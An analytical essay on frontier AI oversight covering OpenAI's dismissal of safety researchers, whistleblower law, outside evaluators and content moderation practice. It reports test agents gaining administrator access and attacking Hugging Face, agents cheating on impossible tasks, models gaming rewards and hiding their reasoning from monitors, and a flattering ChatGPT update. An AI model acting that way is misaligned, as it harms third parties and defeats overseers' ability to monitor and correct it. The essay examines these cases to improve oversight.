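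The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. In a post quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he wrote that the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

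OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

Both sides could be partly right. Staff may have broken a rule that OpenAI is entitled to have, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly against people it found troublesome. Comparing their treatment with that of other employees who used Signal for work or opened an email they shouldn't have would settle this. Korbak says disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley, so there should be plenty of cases to compare. OpenAI could also no longer cite privacy if the three agreed in writing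 to let it publish its reasons. Otherwise, the board's committee could have an outside lawyer read the file and publish a conclusion.

The effect on colleagues is the same whatever the reason for the firings. They saw three people who worked on safety, two of them in close contact with outsiders, lose their jobs for reasons nobody has explained. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the claim, but the fear would be reasonable. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess" where the lines are. Doing so would take little effort and would protect OpenAI's secrets better than an unclear rule does.

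### Warnings from inside both companies

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two main worries, that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get round safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem was fixable. Some feared that executives would put profit first.

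OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff. An open petition asking the US government to slow frontier AI development gives a better indication. Wang counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier labs. Signing a public petition carries some risk at work, so more employees probably agree than signed.

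### Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko

Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Wall Street Journal. The documents revealed the cross-check programme and the company's research on teenagers. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that reporters had read the research selectively.

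Afterwards, Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram and asked the Oversight Board to examine cross-check. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, which led to the lawsuits Meta settled in August 2026. Facebook also closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most of its staff, so later employees with concerns would have access to fewer documents.

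Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff could reach live systems and user data, that the company had broken a 2011 privacy settlement with the FTC, and that India's government had got an agent onto Twitter's payroll. Twitter said it had fired him for poor leadership and performance, and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

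Zatko's allegations had much less effect. He testified to the Senate in September 2022. Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, added the allegations to his court case, then bought the company the next month and made the staff cuts described above. Part of the difference may be that anyone could read and judge Haugen's documents, whereas Zatko's claims depended more on his word and on systems that outsiders could not inspect.

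### What the law protects

Both went to the SEC, a suitable route because they worked for listed companies. Anthropic's stock market listing also protects its staff when they report matters such as misleading investors. A dangerous model doesn't necessarily involve fraud, though, so California and the EU have added rules on AI.

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates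 to employees who use it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy includes the anonymous channel and names the attorney general's hotline, but it does not provide for monthly updates on safety concerns.

Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. Neither it nor SB 53 clearly protects an employee who talks to a journalist or a non-profit. SB 53 might have protected Balesni's conversation with a board member if he was warning of a catastrophic danger, but it would not have protected his messages to Greenblatt.

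The EU's Directive 2019/1937 protects more people, including former employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. If someone is treated badly after reporting, the employer must show that it had another reason for the treatment. The directive can also protect people who go public. OpenAI's policy lists the circumstances in which it does, such as when an authority failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employee in Dublin who told a newspaper about an unsafe model could therefore have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco lacks, provided the report concerned a breach of EU law.

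### Meta's Oversight Board

Outside checks reduce the need for employees to risk their jobs. Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust. The Board picks cases from user appeals and Meta's referrals. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's wider recommendations are not binding, but Meta has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

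In December 2025 the Oversight Board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a good record for advice Meta is free to ignore. But the figure counts every recommendation equally, and a company will most readily accept those that require the least change. In the cross-check case, Meta accepted most of the advice but not the request for view counts, the information outsiders most needed.

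The Board also decides only a few dozen cases a year, and it can't stop Meta from changing the rules. In April 2025, it said Meta had announced its January policy changes hastily, departing from its regular procedure. The Board's strength is that it writes and publishes its own decisions, so Meta's refusals are on record.

### Six days at OpenAI

The METR inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had much deeper access on narrower terms. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one on contract from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. In line with METR's usual policy, they took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

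OpenAI set the period, which by its account ran from the day an agent first gained administrator access to the internal server to the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for studying the break-in, but they exclude the message boards of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed for such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because many of the tasks were impossible and pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. Nine days after the report came out, other researchers revealed the German wiki case, so the question about a broader pattern would have been worth asking.

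OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back on 15 August and provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. The team estimated that it then had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The report appeared ten days after that visit ended. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more data when asked, but a two-day inquiry would have missed a lot.

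The team could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it meant nobody outside could test whether the model would do it again.

The team also had to rely on AI agents for most of the analysis because there was so much text. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

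OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Citing intellectual property, it allowed thirty raw quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report. If the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe an important redaction, the team could flag it publicly. The team also admitted worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting choices, although it stands by its conclusions.

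### Evaluators who stay longer

Both companies have since offered outsiders longer access. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute any redactions. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Withholding the architecture protects a valuable secret, but the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about an architectural choice, a design that hides a model's reasoning. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

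Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's programme began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and that it may publicly explain the limits of its work. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standard for such arrangements exists yet and that it expects to deepen them.

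Apollo's terms include an unusual rule, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This keeps Apollo from publishing gossip as a finding, but employees may hold back remarks if they know Apollo will ask OpenAI to confirm them.

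### Four questions about independence

A reader can judge any outside check by asking who chooses the question, controls the data, pays, and decides what to publish.

| Check | Chooses the question | Controls the data | Pays | Decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | The Board, from appeals and Meta's referrals | Mostly Meta | Meta, through a trust | The Board |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agreed jointly; OpenAI set the dates | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of models | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
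| METR at Anthropic | METR, outside the barred subjects | Anthropic, with broad access for METR | No fee under METR's usual policy | METR, after narrow redactions |
| Yearly audit under the Digital Services Act | The law | The company, which must give access | The company | The company, which must publish the report |

The company controls the data in every case, so an evaluator's right to say publicly what it could not see is very important. Whether the company pays the evaluator probably matters less than it seems. METR took no fee from OpenAI but still felt pressure to stay on good terms with it. The EU's auditors take fees from the companies they audit, but they work on questions that those companies can't narrow.

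The table leaves out who picks the evaluator. In all four cases the company chose the evaluator or set it up, and a company can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. A regulator could instead assign one from an approved list and bill the company. Good evaluators of frontier models are scarce, and some would need time to learn a company's systems, but they could write their reports without worrying about being invited back.

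## Applying content moderation practice to frontier AI

Many of the procedures that outsiders check at AI companies come from social media, and some of them work badly for a chatbot or an agent. The table gives an assessment of whether a company that runs a frontier model can use each of eight standard content moderation practices.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | With changes | They have to guide what a model says as well as what reviewers remove |
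| User reports | Fails | Nobody else sees the conversation, and the user may want the harm |
| Review queues | With changes | People can review accounts and old conversations, but an agent acts before they reach its case |
| Strikes and bans | With changes | A banned user loses no audience and can return within minutes |
| Appeals | With changes | They work for bans, but users may not know that the system has refused or downgraded a request |
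| Shared hash databases | Transfers | People upload known images to chatbots as they do to platforms, though the databases can't match new images or text |
| Outsourced reviewers | With changes | The material is private and sometimes needs a specialist |
| Transparency reports | With changes | Counts of bans say little about a model's answers |

### Private conversations

Private chats with an AI model have no bystanders to report them. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes another source of evidence that these chats lack. Social media teams found that people could easily beat word filters by misspelling slurs, so they learned to watch behaviour instead, such as how fast a post spread and who reshared it. A conversation between one user and one model isn't reshared, so AI companies have to rely much more on the words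 themselves, though they can still compare accounts.

Users' ratings of AI answers can be misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said afterwards that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Many of the users who received the flattery liked it, though a bystander might have reported it.

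Hash matching transfers best because it doesn't depend on someone seeing and reporting the content. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from matching uploads against known images of child sexual abuse. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new abuse material.

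That balance may not last. Kelley and colleagues note that hash matching worked well because a fairly small stock of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, kept circulating. In 2023 a single viral meme led to over a million reports to the center in one day, and the center coped only because software could group the copies. A million different generated images would be much harder to group, and text is harder still because a user can reword a request for help with a weapon indefinitely.

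### Rules for a system that writes the answers

A social network's rules mostly determine whether a post stays up, but an AI company also has to decide what its model should say. For example, someone who asks how many painkillers are dangerous could be a worried parent or a person considering suicide, and a refusal may serve both badly.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Overdorf (2026) argue that a policy given as a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. They discuss systems such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which labels posts according to a written policy and explains each label. Filters also adapt poorly to new rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two models designed to catch unsafe chatbot conversations on posts from the social network Bluesky, and neither beat general-purpose models. The researchers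 attribute this to training on a fixed list of harms. Because the study applied chatbot filters to social media, it is only indirect evidence about how well a platform's moderation tools would work on chatbots.

A company whose own product writes the reply also has less settled legal protection than a platform that hosts other people's posts. Forum AI cites a case against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. A federal judge declined to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's replies, and the case settled in early 2026 before a higher court could rule. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

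Forum AI thinks companies should spend most of their safety effort on training, and that heavy output filtering means something went wrong earlier. That is probably right about a model's ordinary answers. But retraining takes time, while staff can add a filter in an afternoon, so companies may reasonably rely mainly on filters in the week after a new scam appears. Forum AI's business is evaluating model answers, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing training.

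A single model update also changes every answer at once. In the earlier example of a service that gives 20,000 harmful replies a day, an update that doubled the rate would add 20,000 more every day. A good fix is unusually valuable for the same reason. A company can limit the danger by releasing each update to a small share of users first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

### Appeals, reviewers and published counts

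Appeals against bans work much as they do on a social network. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives figures for the second half of 2024 that imply a reversal rate of about 4%. The rise could mean more mistaken bans or more careful reviews. The number of mistaken bans in the first half of 2026 was probably lower than the 1.2 million that an 11% error rate would imply, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

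Refusals are harder to contest, since users have to know about them first. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. University of Chicago researchers who studied moderation in generative AI tools also recommend better feedback and, where possible, warnings instead of blocks. Ruling on an individual refusal would rarely help, because the user will have reworded the question or gone elsewhere by then. Companies could instead collect disputed refusals and test the next model on them.

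Outsourced review needs tighter access rules because a contractor would be reading private conversations. Some subjects, such as biology, also call for experts whom a moderation vendor may not have. The strain on reviewers does carry over from content moderation. *AURA* (2024) treats data labelling, content moderation and red teaming as related forms of "content work", though it cautions against assuming that they are alike. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teamers often have to handle distressing material. Automation could spare them some of it but could also take away their ability to oversee the testing, so the paper proposes using automation to reduce their exposure while leaving judgement to people.

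Transparency reports on frontier AI need different metrics from those used for platforms. Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists both repeated misuse and opening an account from an unsupported country as grounds for a ban, so the total could rise without an increase in dangerous use. The company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the official templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

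Outside researchers can't easily find out what people ask ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Digital Services Act will entitle researchers to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. On a social network, such data includes millions of posts, but other people's chats with ChatGPT aren't public. Researchers can send the model their own questions, but this only tests its answers.

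### Agents and unreleased models

Review queues depend on a reviewer acting before the harm is done. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 180 in the half hour OpenAI gives staff to clear its most severe alerts. So a company has to decide beforehand what an agent may do, and make it stop for approval before it deletes records or sends money. People can review samples of its work afterwards, as they would review closed moderation cases.

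Most content moderation practices depend on users and accounts, so they don't apply to a model before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, when there was no customer to report them, no account to ban and nobody to appeal a decision. Written rules and trained reviewers would still have helped, but the rules would have needed to cover the AI company's own experiments.

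### How platforms extended old rules to AI-generated content

Platforms have mostly dealt with AI-generated posts by adding them to existing rules. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a web scraper on 40 popular social media sites between April and June 2025. From 2,518 pages, they kept 431 relevant passages and sorted them by kind of rule. Of the 40 platforms, 27 described how they govern AI-generated content, and their approaches fell into six categories.

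| Approach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing rules to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Require, encourage or add labels | 18 |
| Give users guidance or controls | 17 |
| Control what the platform's own AI tools produce and how users share it | 14 |
| Limit earnings from AI-generated content | 6 |
| Restrict AI-generated content that breaks no other rule | 5 |

SoundCloud added "including through artificial intelligence" to its ban on impersonation. This is a sensible way to handle a fake profile, since a victim doesn't care which software made it. Gao and colleagues observe that the rule also places responsibility on the person who posts rather than on the AI system.

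That arrangement works less well when the platform supplies the AI system. Nine platforms automatically label output from their own tools, and some add a watermark. But ten tell users how to share that output responsibly, and Pinterest's terms for businesses make the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether it is accurate and suitable. A user who asks for a fake nude is certainly at fault, but blaming the user doesn't help the person depicted if the company's tool generates the image.

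Definitions also vary. Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok counts anything that machine learning has generated or modified, while Pixiv, an art site, counts only work where AI did all or most of the production. A drawing lightly retouched with AI could therefore need a label on TikTok but not on Pixiv. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) describes similar disagreement among moderators of Reddit communities. Some judged a post by its author's intention, and one community banned AI outright.

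Platforms have also mistakenly labeled work that people made themselves. Thirteen platforms add labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal them. Gao and colleagues studied platforms' stated policies, not how they applied them, and cite other research finding that platforms often fail to label content even when it carries standard data about its origin. Their data also predates the Grok scandal, so some rules have probably changed.

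### Controls on a running model

A company that runs its own model can do more than a platform that hosts posts, because every request passes through its computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is running, such as reading its chain of thought. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale, from technology already in use to an academic idea with no working version.

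Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms got the top rating, which means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that the mechanism would withstand an attack. The rating also assumes a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five, and was slightly more cautious about the other two. The counts are therefore a reasonable guide to what companies could build on, but they are a poor measure of how safe their products are.

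Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) can remove the safeguards inside it. Controls outside the model, such as checks on who is using a cloud service, may survive, so it matters a great deal where the model runs.

### What a ban achieves in three settings

If someone runs an investment scam from a social media account with 5,000 followers, a ban cuts them off from those followers, and they have to attract new ones with a replacement account. If they used a chat assistant to write the pitches, a ban there would take away their chat history and perhaps a subscription. If they used a downloaded model, its developer would have no account to ban.

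The useful quantity is the share of time the scammer can keep working. These figures are invented.

| Setting | Time until the company bans the account | Time the scammer needs to get back | Share of time the scammer can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 2 days | 20 days, to find new followers | 9% |
| Chat assistant | 2 days | 15 minutes, to open a new account | Over 99% |
| Chat assistant that verifies phone numbers and payment cards | 2 days | 2 days, to obtain new ones | 50% |
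| Downloaded model | Never | Not needed | 100% |

The ban on the social network works mostly by making the scammer spend time finding an audience. A scammer banned from the chat assistant faces no such delay, so the company has to create one or catch the new account much faster. Catching it within 15 minutes would also cut the scammer's working time to 50%. Stricter verification burdens honest users and excludes people who have no payment card or want to ask about their health anonymously.

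The example slightly overstates how well bans work on social networks, since a scammer can buy a hijacked account that already has followers. It also understates how well they work on chat assistants, because many casual abusers give up after one ban. Companies don't publish how many do. Anthropic's reports count bans but not returning users, so some of the 11.4 million may be repeat bans of the same people. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI missed the attacker's second account.

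When a model can be downloaded, the sites that distribute it can still act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face had guidelines for comments in August 2022 but no published principles for judging models, and that it expanded its list of restricted content in June 2023. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* describes an early test, the June 2022 upload of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notorious forum. Hugging Face later blocked access, which stopped new downloads from the site but left existing copies working. The remaining places to stop the scam are the social network where the pitch appears and the bank that moves the money. Releasing a model's weights therefore shifts part of the developer's safety work to other companies, which may have had no say in the release.

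### Judging cases or running a system

Legal scholars questioned case-by-case moderation before ChatGPT existed. Douek (2022, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*) argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a court that applies rules to one post at a time, and so keep giving users more rights to a hearing. On large platforms, she argues, this produces "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter are made earlier, when companies design the product and choose which errors to tolerate. She recommends that regulators oversee those decisions.

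In an interview published in Hendrix (2022), *The Sunday Show*, Douek said the Oversight Board had received about 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted somebody else's post removed. This is because people care more about their own posts. Nothing suggests that Meta was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

The bias is probably worse for an AI assistant. Users may complain when it refuses a harmless question, but they won't complain when it helps them with a scam, so a company that adjusts its model in response to complaints will tend to make it more permissive. Random samples of conversations are a better basis for these adjustments, which supports Douek's view.

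Klonick (2023) replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that scholars had described moderation as a complex system for two decades, so Douek was criticizing a view that nobody held. The more important objection is that individual cases are parts of the system. Treating cases and systems as alternatives could undo protections for users that campaigners fought hard to win. Cases also reveal faults that averages hide. For example, nobody at Meta looked at three posts about the British riots until the Oversight Board took them up.

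Douek's argument is stronger for a model's answers, since nobody can hold a hearing on a billion conversations a day. Klonick's reply is stronger when a company acts against a person, because someone who has lost an account or faces a police visit over a chat needs a human to review their case, however good the company's decisions are on average.

### Borrowing from trust and safety

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, wants AI companies to use what trust and safety teams learned over two decades. The lessons include assessing risks while a product is still an idea, disclosing failures before they leak, and paying people from affected groups to help design safeguards. Platforms took years to start sharing information about terrorist content, and AI is spreading too fast for companies to repeat such delays. The World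 Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) makes a similar case and reports that the trust and safety and AI safety professions already work together closely.

The best objection to applying content moderation practice to frontier AI is that trust and safety teams mainly learned to find harm after it happened and keep it at a tolerable rate. A platform can be doing well when 0.05% of views are of content that breaks its rules, but nobody would accept that rate for agents breaking out of tests. Vykhrest partly concedes this, saying that frontier models raise new problems of alignment, interpretability and autonomy. Platforms also cut their trust and safety teams even though they knew the lessons those teams had learned.

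This objection applies less to the advice about organisation than to the tools. Early risk assessment would have helped with Grok's image button, and a working channel for outsiders would have helped the owners of the German wiki, but neither would explain why a model learned to evade monitoring.

### Proof of safety before operation

Others look to industries where one failure can kill hundreds. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and British nuclear operators must justify their plants in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose them for advanced AI. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. This would put the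 burden of proof on the company, whereas content moderators usually act after someone has found a violation. Security specialists would add that the argument has to hold against a persistent opponent.

This approach suits irreversible harms, including those that occur during testing. The main difficulty is producing the evidence. Aviation regulators aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers combine the known failure rates of parts and install independent backups. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and two copies of one model make poor backups for each other because they may share the same fault.

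A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a launch date has at least as much reason to assume from the start that its model is safe.

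Supporters can fairly respond that a written argument gives an outside evaluator specific claims to challenge, which a general assurance does not. Requiring one also delays a model's release when the evidence is thin. For ordinary misuse, that delay is a serious drawback. A chatbot with a billion users will help some scammers whatever its developer does, and requiring proof that it won't would keep it off the market for a harm that staff can reduce once they see it.
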